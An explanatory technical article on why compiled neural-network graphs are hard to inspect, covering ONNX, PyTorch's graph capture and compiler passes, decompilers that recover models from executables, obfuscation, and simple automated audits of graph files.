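# Compiled deep-learning graphs: why they resist inspection and how safety properties can be verified on them

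## Programs, computational graphs and weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. During training, an optimisation procedure changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high reward. Before the trained network runs, software usually writes it out as a computational graph, a list of arithmetic operations joined by the data that flows between them. A compiler then translates the graph into machine code for a particular processor. Someone checking the system for safety can count every operation in the graph but cannot work out what the system does from the operations alone, because that depends on the weights.

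### The parts of a graph

The data in a graph is held in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with an element type (such as 32-bit floating point) and a shape. A single number, a vector, a matrix and a stack of matrices are all tensors. An operator is one kind of operation on tensors, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU (rectified linear unit). ReLU is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each node applies one operator, and each edge carries a tensor from the node that produces it to a node that uses it. The edges never form a loop, so one pass through the nodes computes the output.

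ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a widely used file format for such graphs, and most tools that prove statements about networks take ONNX files as input. An ONNX file lists the graph's nodes in an order that ensures each node's inputs are available before it runs. It also holds initializers, the constant tensors that contain the learned weights, and declares the names, types and shapes of the graph's inputs and outputs. ONNX's introduction to the format compares it to a programming language specialised in mathematical functions. The comparison is fair because a trained network without random operators should give the same output for the same input.

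Developers rarely write graphs by hand. They write Python with a library such as PyTorch. In *Deep Learning Compilers*, a lecture for students of compiler construction, Khatchadourian (2026) explains how this code runs. By default, the library carries out each operation as Python reaches it. If the developer marks a function for compilation, the library first records the operations as a graph. A deep-learning compiler then rewrites the graph through several intermediate representations, which are forms of the program between source code and machine code, until it can emit instructions for the chip. The purpose is to make the code run faster, and Khatchadourian says that optimised code can run 10 to 100 times faster than naive code.

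### Two networks with the same graph

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies the input vector x by a 2 × 2 weight matrix W1, applies ReLU to both results, and adds the two values that come out. The addition is itself a matrix multiplication, by the row W2 = [1, 1]. In pseudo-code close to ONNX's own, the graph is:

```
Input:        float[2,1] x
Initializer:  float[2,2] W1, float[1,2] W2
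Output:       float[1,1] y

h = MatMul(W1, x)
r = Relu(h)
y = MatMul(W2, r)
```

Take W1 = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]. Its two rows produce x1 − x2 and x2. Since x2 is never negative, ReLU leaves the value x2 alone, and the output is max(0, x1 − x2) + x2. If x1 is the larger input this comes to x1, and otherwise it comes to x2. The network therefore computes the larger of its inputs, which a programmer would write in one line:

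```
def f(x1, x2): return max(x1, x2)
```

Now change the 0 in the bottom-left corner of W1 to −1, so that W1 = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. The rows produce x1 − x2 and x2 − x1. At most one of these is positive, ReLU sets the other to zero, and the output is the distance between the inputs:

```
def g(x1, x2): return abs(x1 - x2)
```

A few inputs, followed through h, r and y, show the two networks at work.

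| Input (x1, x2) | Max network | Distance network |
|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.25) → (0.5, 0.25) → 0.75 | (0.5, −0.5) → (0.5, 0) → 0.5 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | (−0.5, 0.75) → (0, 0.75) → 0.75 | (−0.5, 0.5) → (0, 0.5) → 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) → (1, 0) → 1 | (1, −1) → (1, 0) → 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) → (0, 1) → 1 | (0, 0) → (0, 0) → 0 |

Both networks have the same three nodes and the same tensor shapes. The ONNX specification lets a model store the raw data of its large tensors in a separate file. If both networks use the same name for this file and omit the optional checksum, their graph files can match byte for byte, even though one network computes a maximum and the other a distance.

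Testing may not quickly distinguish the two networks either, because they agree whenever one of the inputs is 0. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the max network computes OR and the distance network computes exclusive OR, which differ only at (1, 1).

However, networks with different weights can compute the same function. In the max network, swapping the two rows of W1 leaves the output unchanged because W2 gives both hidden values the same weight. Doubling the top row of W1 and halving the matching entry of W2 also preserves the function. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes audits that reorder and rescale parts of a network without altering its function, then test whether a reader of weights, such as a language model, still recognises what the network computes. Comparing two sets of weights number by number is a poor guide to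 behaviour, since changing one number turned a maximum into a distance, while changing every row may have no effect on the function.

The readable program f also depends on the range of the inputs. For x1 = −1 and x2 = −0.5, the max network returns 0 instead of the larger input, −0.5. An ONNX file has fields for the type and shape of an input but none for the range of values the developer intended, which at best appears in a free-text note.

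### What a reader of code has to go on

Strictly speaking, the graph is a program too. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, write a very similar two-input network as straight-line code, that is, code without loops. Each neuron (one number in one of the tensors that pass between layers) becomes a variable that gets its value once. The max network in that form is:

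```
h1 = 1*x1 - 1*x2
h2 = 0*x1 + 1*x2
r1 = max(0, h1)
r2 = max(0, h2)
y  = 1*r1 + 1*r2
```

Each of the five lines is simple arithmetic, but finding max(x1, x2) in them still takes some algebra, which is easy at this length. Programmers read much longer programs, but they have help that a graph mostly lacks.

Programmers give variables names such as `speed_limit` to tell readers what they stand for. An ONNX graph also needs names, because an edge exists only where one node lists another node's output by name, but any unique string will do. A node's own name is optional and used only for diagnostics. Better naming rules would not help much, because it is often unclear what there is to name. Singh and colleagues point out that individual neurons, unlike program variables, have no semantic meaning. In the max network, one could call r1 "the amount by which x1 exceeds x2" because somebody chose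 these weights for a purpose.

In ordinary code, you can also read the condition of each branch, such as "if the applicant is under 18, refuse the loan." ONNX has operators for branches and loops, but its introduction describes them as usually slow and complex, and advises developers to avoid them where possible. Typical networks distinguish cases with ReLUs instead. Each ReLU has two cases, and the sign of a weighted sum determines which one applies. For r1 the condition is x1 > x2, which is easy to read. With several hundred inputs, the condition is that a sum of several hundred products exceeds zero, and in later layers the terms of that sum are themselves computed from the outputs of earlier ReLUs.

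In well-organized code, each function does one job, so a reader can check it alone and then rely on it. ONNX functions group recurring combinations of operators, which makes a file shorter and can make the model run faster, but they divide the graph by type of arithmetic rather than by task. Training does not necessarily put pedestrian detection in one node and the decision to brake in another, and the same matrix multiplication may contribute to both.

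The ONNX specification recommends documentation strings, and a developer could attach one to every node as a comment. But the developer of a trained network knows the operator and tensor shapes at a node and usually doesn't know what role the node took on in training, so the comment would repeat what the graph already contains.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks, often compare their work to studying a program without its source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah likens the weights to a program's binary and the network's architecture to the virtual machine that runs it. On this view the graph mostly describes the machine, so two different programs can share it. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out a limit to the analogy. Ordinary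 developers write source code and compile it, but training goes directly from an objective to a set of weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Someone reverse engineering a trained network therefore can't assume, as an engineer decompiling ordinary software can, that a readable version once existed.

### A statement about every input

Even without a readable version, one can ask precise questions about a network. A property is a statement that for every input in a given set the output satisfies a given constraint. Singh and colleagues call the two parts the precondition and the postcondition. For the max network, a simple property is:

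> For all x1 and x2 in [0, 1], the output y is at most 1.

Anyone who knows that the network computes a maximum can see why this should be true, but a verifier (a program that tries to prove a property or find an input that breaks it) has to start from three nodes and six weights. Test runs cannot settle the question, because the square of possible inputs contains infinitely many points and a test suite covers only finitely many.

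Software engineers ask the same kind of question about ordinary code, so one could write the network as a C program and give it to a software verifier. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this and reports that software verifiers struggle with the larger benchmark networks. An earlier comparison found that they run out of time more often than verifiers built for neural networks.

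### Three sources of opacity

Several different things make a compiled network hard to understand, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The two small networks show that the behaviour is in the weights. How much this hides the behaviour seems to depend on where the weights came from. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) examined networks whose weights were written directly by a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without training. One of them plays the game Breakout, and only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. Two language models were given the weights and the game's rules and told not to run the network. Each translated the network into a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

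Trained networks were harder to interpret. The researchers trained networks on three new games and showed Astra the weights. It recovered the layout of the board every time but mostly missed the rules. For a Whac-A-Mole network, it found all nine holes but did not notice that the player hits a mole with the "do nothing" action. The comparison with the Breakout network is imperfect, because the models that translated that network could analyse its weights with Python, whereas Astra had no tools for the new games. The work was also a three-day sprint on small networks, with few runs per condition. Still, the difference is what one would expect, since the weights of the Breakout network, like those of the max network, follow a plan that makes them legible.

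Compilation also hides structure that the graph still had. For instance, a compiler may merge the first matrix multiplication of the max network with the ReLU that follows it (fusion), so that h no longer exists as a separate tensor in memory. Khatchadourian counts this among the field's unsolved problems, writing that "the kernel that ran is not the code you wrote". A kernel is a piece of code that runs as one unit on the processor. This loss is avoidable in principle, because anyone who has kept the original graph can go back to it, but the graph does not explain the weights.

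The formulas above describe the theoretical network, a function on exact real numbers. The deployed network, which particular software and hardware compute, rounds numbers to a finite-precision format such as float32. For example, float32 can represent both x1 = 1 − 2⁻²⁴ and x2 = 2⁻²⁵ exactly. The max network should return x1 for these inputs, but in float32 with the usual rounding it returns 1 − 2⁻²³, which is slightly too small. The graph does not determine such details, because ONNX deliberately does not specify how a runtime carries out the operators.

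Some deployed networks match their theoretical versions exactly. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) write the inputs and weights of each layer as whole-number multiples of a power of two, so that every sum in the layer is a whole number of equal steps. If the absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to at most 2²⁴ steps (about 16.8 million), float32 computes the sum exactly and in any order, provided that the hardware rounds in the standard way and no number is too small or too large for the format. If the inputs of the max network are restricted to multiples of 1/256, the largest total is 512 steps, so the deployed network equals the theoretical one. The condition suits weights such as 1 and −1 but fails for 0.01, which has no short binary form, and trained weights rarely have one either. A proof about a network that fails the condition needs a separate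 bound on the rounding error before it applies to the program that runs.

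## What a compiler does to the graph

The rounding error in a deployed network depends on which operations the processor carries out and in what order, and the compiler largely determines both. Before it can do so it needs a graph, and parts of the developer's program may already go missing when the software extracts one. A small addition to the max network shows how. The network gives wrong answers for negative inputs, so a careful developer might write it in PyTorch with a check at the top:

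```
class MaxNet(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        if x.min() < 0:
            return torch.tensor([[-1.0]])   # invalid input
        h = self.W1 @ x
        r = torch.relu(h)
        return self.W2 @ r
```

The symbol @ stands for matrix multiplication. For the inputs −1 and −0.5 this program returns the error code −1 instead of 0.

PyTorch's `torch.compile` works while the program is running. PyTorch's *torch.compiler* (2023) lists the three main components of `torch.compile`: TorchDynamo captures graphs from the Python code, AOTAutograd adds the backward pass (the calculation of gradients, which training needs), and TorchInductor turns the graphs into fast code. PyTorch also offers `torch.export`, which works ahead of time and produces one complete graph that a developer can save and run without Python.

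### Capturing the graph

Software usually captures a graph by tracing, which means running the function on an example input and recording each tensor operation. The example input (0.75, 0.25) passes the check in the program above, so the program then runs a matrix multiplication, a ReLU and a second matrix multiplication. A simple tracer records this path but not the line that returns −1.

An older PyTorch tool, `torch.jit.trace`, works like this. It warns that the trace "might not generalize to other inputs", as reproduced in the forum thread *Scripting vs tracing*, but it still produces a graph, which returns 0 for (−1, −0.5). Tracing also fixes the number of times a loop runs. Core ML Tools' *Model Scripting*, a guide to Apple's model converter, describes a network that repeats a convolution until its output meets some condition. If the loop runs five times on the example input, the traced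 model always computes five convolutions, though a different example might have given four. PyTorch deprecated `torch.jit` in version 2.10 and directs users to the two newer routes.

`torch.export`, by contrast, traces with fake tensors, which have a shape and an element type but contain no numbers, according to PyTorch's *torch.export Programming Model* (2024). It therefore cannot tell whether `x.min()` is below zero, and it stops with an error. The developer has to rewrite the branch with the operator `torch.cond`, which puts both alternatives in the graph.

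`torch.compile` accepts the program as it stands. TorchDynamo interprets Python bytecode, the simple instructions into which Python translates source code. When it reaches something it cannot trace, such as an if-statement that depends on the data, it creates what PyTorch's *Dynamo Core Concepts* (2025) calls a graph break. PyTorch compiles the graph it has so far, lets ordinary Python run the unsupported code, and starts a new graph afterwards. The check on negative inputs still runs, but in Python, between two graphs. Someone who inspects only the graph with the matrix multiplications sees the bare max network and might wrongly conclude that nothing catches negative inputs. According to a tutorial at the chip conference Hot Chips (2023), TorchDynamo analyses the code after a break only when the program reaches it, so PyTorch does not compile the code that handles negative inputs until the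 first one arrives.

Following every branch in advance would be impractical because of the "combinatorially exploding number of paths" (PyTorch's *torch.export*, 2025). A program with 20 independent two-way branches has 2²⁰ paths, or about a million.

TorchDynamo attaches guards to each graph, which are conditions for the graph to be valid that PyTorch tests at every call. They typically cover the type, shape, element type and device of each input tensor, and the values of some ordinary Python variables. In an example from the Hot Chips tutorial, a function takes a tensor a and a number b. The captured graph applies ReLU to a (under the name `clamp_min`) and multiplies the result by 3. The graph doesn't contain b, but one guard requires that b equal 0. For any other b, the function may do something else. If no compiled version passes its guards, PyTorch traces the function again and compiles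 a new version. A property proven for a captured graph therefore holds for the program only on calls that satisfy that graph's guards.

`torch.export` fixes some values permanently. PyTorch's documentation gives the example of a function that computes x + (y + 7), where x is a tensor and y an ordinary number. After export with y = 3, the graph computes x + 10, and neither 3 nor 7 appears in its code. Passing a different y later causes an error. Settings stored in the model are less safe, because the exported code never reads them again. Suppose the developer had put the input check behind a line such as `if self.check_inputs:` and exported the model with the setting switched off. The graph would contain neither the check nor the setting, and no error would occur. nnScaler, a library for distributing training over many processors, behaves similarly. According to its *PyTorch control flow*,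 only the executed branch of an if-statement enters the graph, so a model with separate code for training and validation uses the same code for both.

Capture also flattens the program. A PyTorch model usually consists of modules nested inside other modules, and `torch.export` copies their contents into one list of operators. It does record the source line that produced each node. The weights become inputs to the graph, and their values are stored alongside it in the exported program.

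### Reducing the set of operators

PyTorch has many operators, some of which are variants of each other. Decomposition rewrites them in terms of a smaller set, so developers of a backend (the part of a compiler that generates code for particular hardware) have fewer cases to implement. PyTorch estimates that a newly exported graph may use any of about 3,000 operators. Removing those that overwrite their inputs leaves about 2,000, and a further round of decomposition reduces them to about 180, the set called Core ATen. For example, `add_`, which stores a sum in place of one of its inputs, becomes `add`, which returns a new tensor. The operator for two-dimensional convolution becomes a general one that also covers the one-dimensional case.

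A lower-level set, described in PyTorch's *IRs* (2022), breaks operators down further, although the max network has almost nothing to decompose. When a programmer adds a whole number to a decimal one, PyTorch automatically converts the whole number to a decimal. When a programmer adds a single number to a matrix, PyTorch expands the number to the matrix's shape. In the lower-level set, both steps appear as separate operators. Decomposition can therefore show steps that the source code leaves implicit, but it makes the graph longer and may make a familiar operation harder to recognize.

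### Folding constants

If all the inputs of an operation are known before the program runs, the compiler can do the calculation once and store the result. The step from 3 + 7 to 10 is a case of this constant folding. It can also combine constants from different layers, as Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, a study of security flaws in deep-learning compilers, show with a model of two operators. They compiled it with TVM, an open-source compiler, and compared the two versions:

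```
before:  y = ((0.1*x + 0.3) - 0.1) / sqrt(1.0)
after:   y = 0.1*x + 0.2
```

The first operator multiplies by a weight of 0.1 and adds 0.3. The second subtracts 0.1 and divides by √1.0, which is the form of batch normalisation, a layer that standardises values with a mean and variance collected during training. Write w and b for the constants of the first operator, and m and v for the mean and variance. Then

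```
((w*x + b) - m) / sqrt(v)  =  (w / sqrt(v)) * x  +  (b - m) / sqrt(v)
```

The compiler computes the two bracketed constants on the right, here 0.1 and 0.2, and replaces both operators with one. The program then has fewer parameters to read from memory and one fewer kernel to launch.

On this reading, the 0.1 in the original model's second operator was the average value that reached that point during training. No constant in the compiled model represents that average. Nobody can recover the original constants from the compiled ones, because four constants have become two, and 0.2 could equally have come from 0.5 − 0.3. A researcher who wanted to know how the network standardises its data would need the original graph.

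The two versions are equal in exact arithmetic but can differ slightly in float32. If the model stores its constants in float32, the subtraction 0.3 − 0.1 gives a result one step above the float32 number nearest to 0.2. For x = 2, the original returns the float32 number nearest to 0.4, and the folded version returns the next one up, a difference of about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

ReLU limits such folding. Without the ReLU in the max network, a compiler could multiply W2 by W1 in advance and get [1, 0], which would reduce the network to y = x1. With the ReLU, no single matrix can replace the two, because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. Folding can simplify the linear parts of a network, but it does not remove the case distinctions that make the behaviour hard to read.

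### Fusion, memory layout and precision

Fusion, unlike folding, need not change any constants. In the max network, it saves time because the fused kernel does not write h to memory and read it back. PyTorch (2026) announced that version 2.14 extends fusion to a family of kernels built on Nvidia's own matrix library. These kernels can now also add a bias, apply a chain of simple operations, or sum over the result.

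TorchInductor also merges operations that do not feed into each other. PyTorch 2.10, released in January 2026, used such "combo kernels" to reduce the overhead of starting many small kernels (PyTorch, 2026). A kernel can therefore contain several unrelated calculations, so individual kernels probably do not correspond to distinct parts of the network's behaviour.

The compiler may also change the memory layout, the order in which a tensor's numbers are stored. The matrix W1 of the max network is stored as 1, −1, 0, 1 row by row, or as 1, 0, −1, 1 column by column. A reader who knows the order can recover the matrix, but one who guesses wrong gets its transpose, which generally gives a different function (although with W1 the network still computes the maximum).

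Storing weights in fewer bits saves memory and time but destroys information. Compilers usually do this at the developer's request. PyTorch (2026) added support in version 2.12 for saving exported models in Microscaling formats, in which a block of numbers shares one scale factor. Version 2.14 can fuse further operations into matrix multiplications in NVFP4, an Nvidia format whose four bits can distinguish at most 16 values.

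Suppose that training had left −0.04 in the bottom-left corner of W1, where the max network has 0. For the input (0.75, 0.25), the trained network would return 0.72. In a format with steps of 0.1, −0.04 rounds to 0 and the other weights stay the same, so the compiled network computes the maximum exactly and returns 0.75. The change is an improvement here, but nobody could tell from the compiled weights that it had happened.

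### Generating the code

At the end of the pipeline, TorchInductor writes the kernels. For graphics processors from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, it mostly writes them in Triton, a language for such kernels, and Triton's own compiler translates them into machine code. Kernels for the same matrix multiplication can differ in how they cut the matrices into blocks and in what order they add up the products. When autotuning is on, TorchInductor times several candidates and keeps the fastest, so the timings can decide the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The order makes no difference in the max network, where each sum has only two terms, but several hundred products can be added in a vast number of orders.

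Machine code no longer labels operators or tensors. Chen and colleagues note that a compiled model is typically a stripped binary that lacks functions such as gradient calculation. Their method needed gradients, so they used the original model instead, reasoning that the two give similar outputs for the same input. An analyst whose tools need gradients would have to do the same.

Other compilers work in much the same way. Chen and colleagues, who give TVM and Google's XLA as examples, describe a general split between a frontend that applies hardware-independent optimisations such as fusion and a backend that adapts the result to a particular chip. For someone inspecting the graph, the compilers differ mainly in how they receive it. ONNX Runtime starts from an ONNX file, so another tool has already captured the graph, and the file has no dedicated field for a condition such as "b was 0 during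 tracing". TVM can work alone or as a backend for `torch.compile`, where TorchDynamo still captures the graph. XLA usually receives its graphs from TensorFlow or JAX, two other libraries for writing networks. When Chen and colleagues compared models before and after compilation with `torch.compile`, TVM and ONNX Runtime, none of the three reproduced the original outputs exactly.

### Which losses can be undone

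The table lists what each step removes and whether a reader can recover it from the compiled result and the records stored with it. The order of the steps varies between compilers, and some steps are optional.

| Step | Goes in | Comes out | What is lost | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Python code and an example input | Graph, often with guards | Names and module boundaries | Mostly, from the source lines recorded with the nodes |
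| | | | Untraced branches, fixed settings | No |
| Decomposition | Graph with many kinds of operator | Longer graph with fewer kinds | Names of the original operators | Often, by recognising the pattern |
| Constant folding | Operators with separate constants | Fewer operators, new constants | The original constants | No |
| Fusion | Separate operators | Kernels that combine several | Intermediate tensors such as h | Yes, by computing them again |
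| Memory layout | Tensors in the usual order | Tensors in another order | The usual order | Yes, if the new order is known |
| Lower precision | Weights in, say, float32 | Weights in fewer bits | The smaller digits | No |
| Code generation | Kernels as a plan | Machine code | Operators and shapes as labelled objects | In part |

A developer who has kept the source code and original weights can look up everything in this table, but some of the losses also change what the program does. If a branch containing an input check is missing, the developer can find the check in the source code, but the exported program will still run without it. Lower precision also changes the program's behavior, while a missing name affects only what a reader knows, so looking it up solves the problem. Constant folding falls between these cases because it removes the meaning of the constants but changes the outputs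 very little.

### Many compiled graphs from one model

A model can also have several compiled graphs. Suppose a program calls the max network on a single pair of inputs, a tensor of shape 2 × 1, and then on 100 pairs at once, a tensor of shape 2 × 100. By default, `torch.compile` first produces a graph for the exact shape 2 × 1. The second call fails the guard on the shape, so PyTorch compiles the function again, producing a second graph in which the number of columns is a variable. Branches that depend on the data can add more graphs. PyTorch's *Introducing depyf* (2024), which presents a tool for viewing the output of each compilation stage, includes a short function with one such branch that yields three graphs, one up to the test and one for each outcome.

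The compiled code also depends on the hardware. For AMD's RDNA3 graphics processors, version 2.14 chooses the block size in one kind of attention kernel based on the length of the text. Attention is the operation language models use to relate words to each other. Large models run on many processors at once, and each processor normally compiles its own copy. Version 2.14 also has an experimental option to compile once and share the result. To make this work, the developers had to stop the compiler from writing each processor's number into the code.

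The kernels can also depend on the compiler version. According to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.12.0*, a copy of the release notes, version 2.11 delayed finalizing memory layouts when autotuning was on, which left more opportunities for fusion. The delay caused failures in some cases, so version 2.12 went back to finalizing layouts immediately. A developer who upgraded between these versions could get different kernels from the same source code, weights and hardware.

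Developers can limit this variety. PyTorch 2.14 lets them declare in the source code which dimensions of a tensor may vary. The compiler then cannot silently specialize the graph to the first size it receives, but code that branches on such a dimension now causes an error where PyTorch would previously have added a guard. A graph from `torch.export` is also more stable than the final kernels, because PyTorch makes it once, before most of the hardware-specific steps. It is a reasonable graph to inspect if the inspector also has the weights and the conditions of the trace, and knows what the compiler did to the graph afterwards.

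## What can be read back from a compiled graph

An inspector with a graph exported as an ONNX file can start by drawing it in Netron, a free viewer for ONNX and many other model formats. Netron shows each operator as a box and each tensor as an arrow. For the max network, it draws three boxes in a column, labeled MatMul, Relu and MatMul. Clicking the first box shows the matrix W1, and the 0 in its bottom-left corner is the only difference from the distance network.

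A model with thousands of operators is hard to read as one diagram. Google's Model Explorer groups operators into layers that a reader can open and close, and it can show two graphs side by side, such as a model before and after conversion. The grouping depends on the names in the file, so it is less helpful if an earlier tool has dropped them.

Viewers such as Netron and Model Explorer can show which operators a model contains, the shape of a tensor at a given point and which nodes feed a given output. Neither runs the model, so a reader cannot see which values an input produces. They also cannot show the Python code that surrounded the graph, because the file never contained it.

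### Following PyTorch's compiler

For a program that uses `torch.compile`, setting the environment variable `TORCH_LOGS` to `graph_breaks,guards,recompiles` makes PyTorch log each graph break, the guards on each graph and the reason for each recompilation. For the max network with its input check, the log would show a graph break at the line `if x.min() < 0`. If the program later switched from one pair of inputs to 100, the log would also show the guard that failed. The `output_code` option prints the code that TorchInductor generated.

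The logs explain why a program has several graphs, but they are a list of events, and the developer still has to work out how the graphs fit together. PyTorch connects them with new Python bytecode, for which no source file exists. depyf translates this bytecode back into Python. Going by a similar example from You, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *depyf*, the result for the max network should look roughly like this, with the names simplified:

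```
def forward(self, x):
    negative = compiled_fn_0(x)[0]   # graph 1: x.min() < 0
    if negative:
        return resume_1(self, x)     # returns -1
    return resume_2(self, x)         # leads to graph 2, the max network
```

Here the input check is visible again.

The decompiler goes through the bytecode one instruction at a time, but works with pieces of text instead of values. depyf's *Developer Documentation* gives the example of a function that returns a + b. The first two instructions put the texts "a" and "b" on a stack. The addition instruction replaces them with "a + b", and the last instruction adds `return` in front. Python has about 200 kinds of instruction, and depyf needs a rule for each. In tests by You et al., depyf correctly decompiled the bytecode for all 140 PyTorch models, while the only other decompiler that worked on any of them succeeded on 27.

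depyf saves the recovered code to disk and gets Python to run a version compiled from that file, so a debugger can stop at every line. This also works inside a captured graph, which normally runs as a single unit. If the output is NaN ("not a number", the result of calculations such as 0/0), the developer can step through the graph and find the operation that first produced it.

However, depyf only captures graphs that PyTorch compiled while the program was running. In an example by You and colleagues, a function takes the cosine of a tensor twice and then branches on whether the mean exceeds 0.5. They call it on 100 random inputs. The function could have three graphs, but depyf outputs files for only two. The first cosine is always between −1 and 1, so the second is at least 0.54 and the mean always exceeds 0.5. In general, a missing graph could belong to an impossible branch or to one that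 no test input reached, and the files look the same in both cases.

### From an executable back to a graph

All of these tools need a graph file or the running Python program. A manufacturer may instead ship a single executable, which compilers such as TVM and Facebook's Glow can produce for ordinary processors. The executable contains the weights and the machine code for each operator, but no labels. An ordinary decompiler would turn it into C-like code full of nested loops and multiplications, but would not identify a set of loops as a convolution (an operator that slides a small grid of weights over an image).

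*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents BTD, a decompiler that recovers the network itself. BTD relies on operators having exact mathematical definitions. Compilers can produce very different machine code for a convolution, but the code must still compute the same sums of products.

BTD first identifies the operators. A compiler usually turns each operator, or each group of fused operators, into one function in machine code. BTD splits the names of the function's instructions into common parts, so that variants such as `mulps` and `vmulps` (both multiply several numbers at once) look alike. A small neural network then predicts from the sequence of parts which operators the function carries out.

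To find the connections, BTD runs the program and records the memory addresses that each function reads from and writes to. If one function writes its output where another reads its input, the graph has an edge between them. One input is enough because these networks run every operator on every input, whereas a single test run of ordinary software usually misses much of the code. For an image model, the input can be a meaningless image.

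The shapes of the tensors come from symbolic execution, which follows the instructions with symbols in place of numbers and ends up with a formula for the output. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a small convolution. Writing each address as a distance in bytes from the start of its tensor, the formula for one output value is:

```
out = in[0]*w[0] + in[4]*w[4] + in[12]*w[8] + in[16]*w[12]
```

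A float32 number takes up four bytes, so in[0] and in[4] are neighbours. The next input, in[12], is three numbers after the first, which suggests that each input row has three numbers and that in[12] starts the second row. The formula uses two numbers from each of two rows, so the grid of weights is 2 × 2. For the max network's first fused kernel, the formula for r1 would be `max(in[0]*w[0] + in[4]*w[4], 0)`, where the `max` shows that the kernel includes a ReLU.

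Once BTD has located the weights and determined how the compiler arranged them, it copies them from memory while the program runs. It can then write out the whole model.

Liu and colleagues tested BTD on 65 executables from eight versions of three compilers. The models, nearly all for images, had 675 operators and more than 178 million weights in total. To check a result, the researchers rebuilt the recovered model in PyTorch, compiled it again and compared its predictions with those of the original executable, using 100 images for each image classifier. BTD recovered 59 of the 65 models correctly, and an experienced user could quickly fix three of the other six. In one failure, the compiler had stored about 73,000 weights of a convolution in an order that BTD's rules did not cover.

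Later work casts doubt on BTD's first step, identifying the operators. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *NeuroDeX* that about 58% of BTD's training data for TVM, and 18% for Glow, also appeared in its test data. After they removed the overlap and retrained the operator classifier, its average accuracy was 55% to 80%, depending on the compiler version and settings, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported at least 98% for every model. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing tool, but they also found that BTD recovered all the models once they had corrected the operator names, so the weakness seems confined to that step.

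The tool NeuroDeX uses tensor shapes to narrow down which operator a decompiled function could be, then gives the code to a language model to identify it. The language model also uses constants in the code as clues. Repeated multiplication by 0.020408, about 1/49, indicates an average over a 7 × 7 window. It sometimes gets these wrong, and once interpreted 0.00591716, or 1/169, as a window of width 17 instead of 13. NeuroDeX identified 99.2% of operators correctly in TVM executables and 97.6% in Glow executables. After corrections, some made by hand, the models recovered from 88 executables with full-precision weights were nearly identical to the originals.

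NeuroDeX did less well on eight executables with low-precision weights, where the recovered model chose the same label as the original, out of 1,000 possible labels, for 72% of images on average. When the researchers kept the graph but trained new weights on the same 5,000 images that NeuroDeX could use, the best result was 0.6%.

*NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) also analyses the program while it runs, with a focus on small devices. According to Li and colleagues, it supports only 12 operators and does not handle compiler optimisations well.

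Many models never become standalone executables. Li and colleagues knew of no mature way to compile language models into such executables for small devices, and the software that runs language models usually loads the weights from separate files. Phone apps often contain a model file as well. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. It also describes a tool that converted 92.6% of 244 real-world models from TFLite, a format for small devices, into PyTorch models. Most large models need little decompilation once an outside inspector has the files, so getting the files is likely to be the main problem.

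### Obfuscation

Developers who want to protect a model from copying can make the program deliberately hard to read. *FlatD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) does this by hiding the loops. Machine code consists of short blocks of instructions connected by jumps, and the pattern of jumps in a convolution's nested loops helps a decompiler recognise the convolution. In a program protected by FlatD, each block ends by calculating the next block's address using a secret number that the program computes only when it runs, so a disassembler that examines the file without running it cannot reconstruct the loops.

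BTD recognised every operator in the four test programs before FlatD was applied, and between 38% and 65% of them afterwards. It still recognised more than 90% when the programs were protected with an older obfuscator that also rearranges the jumps. In a separate speed test, programs took 1.3 to 2.8 times as long to run with FlatD.

FlatD does not hide the weights, the connections between operators, or settings such as the size of a pooling window. An analyst could still find the connections by running the program, and might identify an unnamed operator by recording its inputs and outputs and trying formulas until one fits. NeuroDeX uses this kind of trial and error to find the window size in one type of pooling. Li and colleagues expect that obfuscation could stop their tool from recognizing operators, but they did not test this.

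Other schemes protect the model file. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) describes one that gives the operators random names and moves the weights into the code of a custom library. A viewer would show such a model as a diagram with meaningless operator names and no weights. Extraction is harder but still possible, because the weights are in the library. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for DNN Binaries with MBA Obfuscation* (2026) is about disguising the arithmetic.

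Obfuscation is mainly a problem for inspectors who work without the developer's help. A cooperative developer can hand over the original graph, but the inspector then needs evidence that the shipped program matches it.

### Auditing a graph file

With the graph file in hand, an inspector can check it automatically without running the model. The simplest audit compares the file with the architecture that the developer declared. For the max network, the declaration might be "two matrix multiplications with a ReLU between them and six weights." A few lines of Python count the operators:

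```
import onnx
from collections import Counter

model = onnx.load("max.onnx")
print(Counter(node.op_type for node in model.graph.node))
# Counter({'MatMul': 2, 'Relu': 1})
```

A fuller audit would also compare the connections, the tensor shapes and the number of weights. It works best on the exported graph, because a compiler may legitimately merge or replace operators later. An unexplained extra operator or second output would be a reason to question the developer. The distance network would pass this audit too, so the inspector should also compare a checksum of the weights with that of an approved version. A matching checksum proves that the weights have not changed since approval, but not that the approved weights were safe.

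An audit can also flag operators that are unexpected in a given kind of model, especially comparisons such as `Less` and control-flow operators such as `If` and `Loop`, which a plain image classifier has little need for. It should also flag operators from outside ONNX's standard set, because their code is in a separate library and the graph does not define what they compute.

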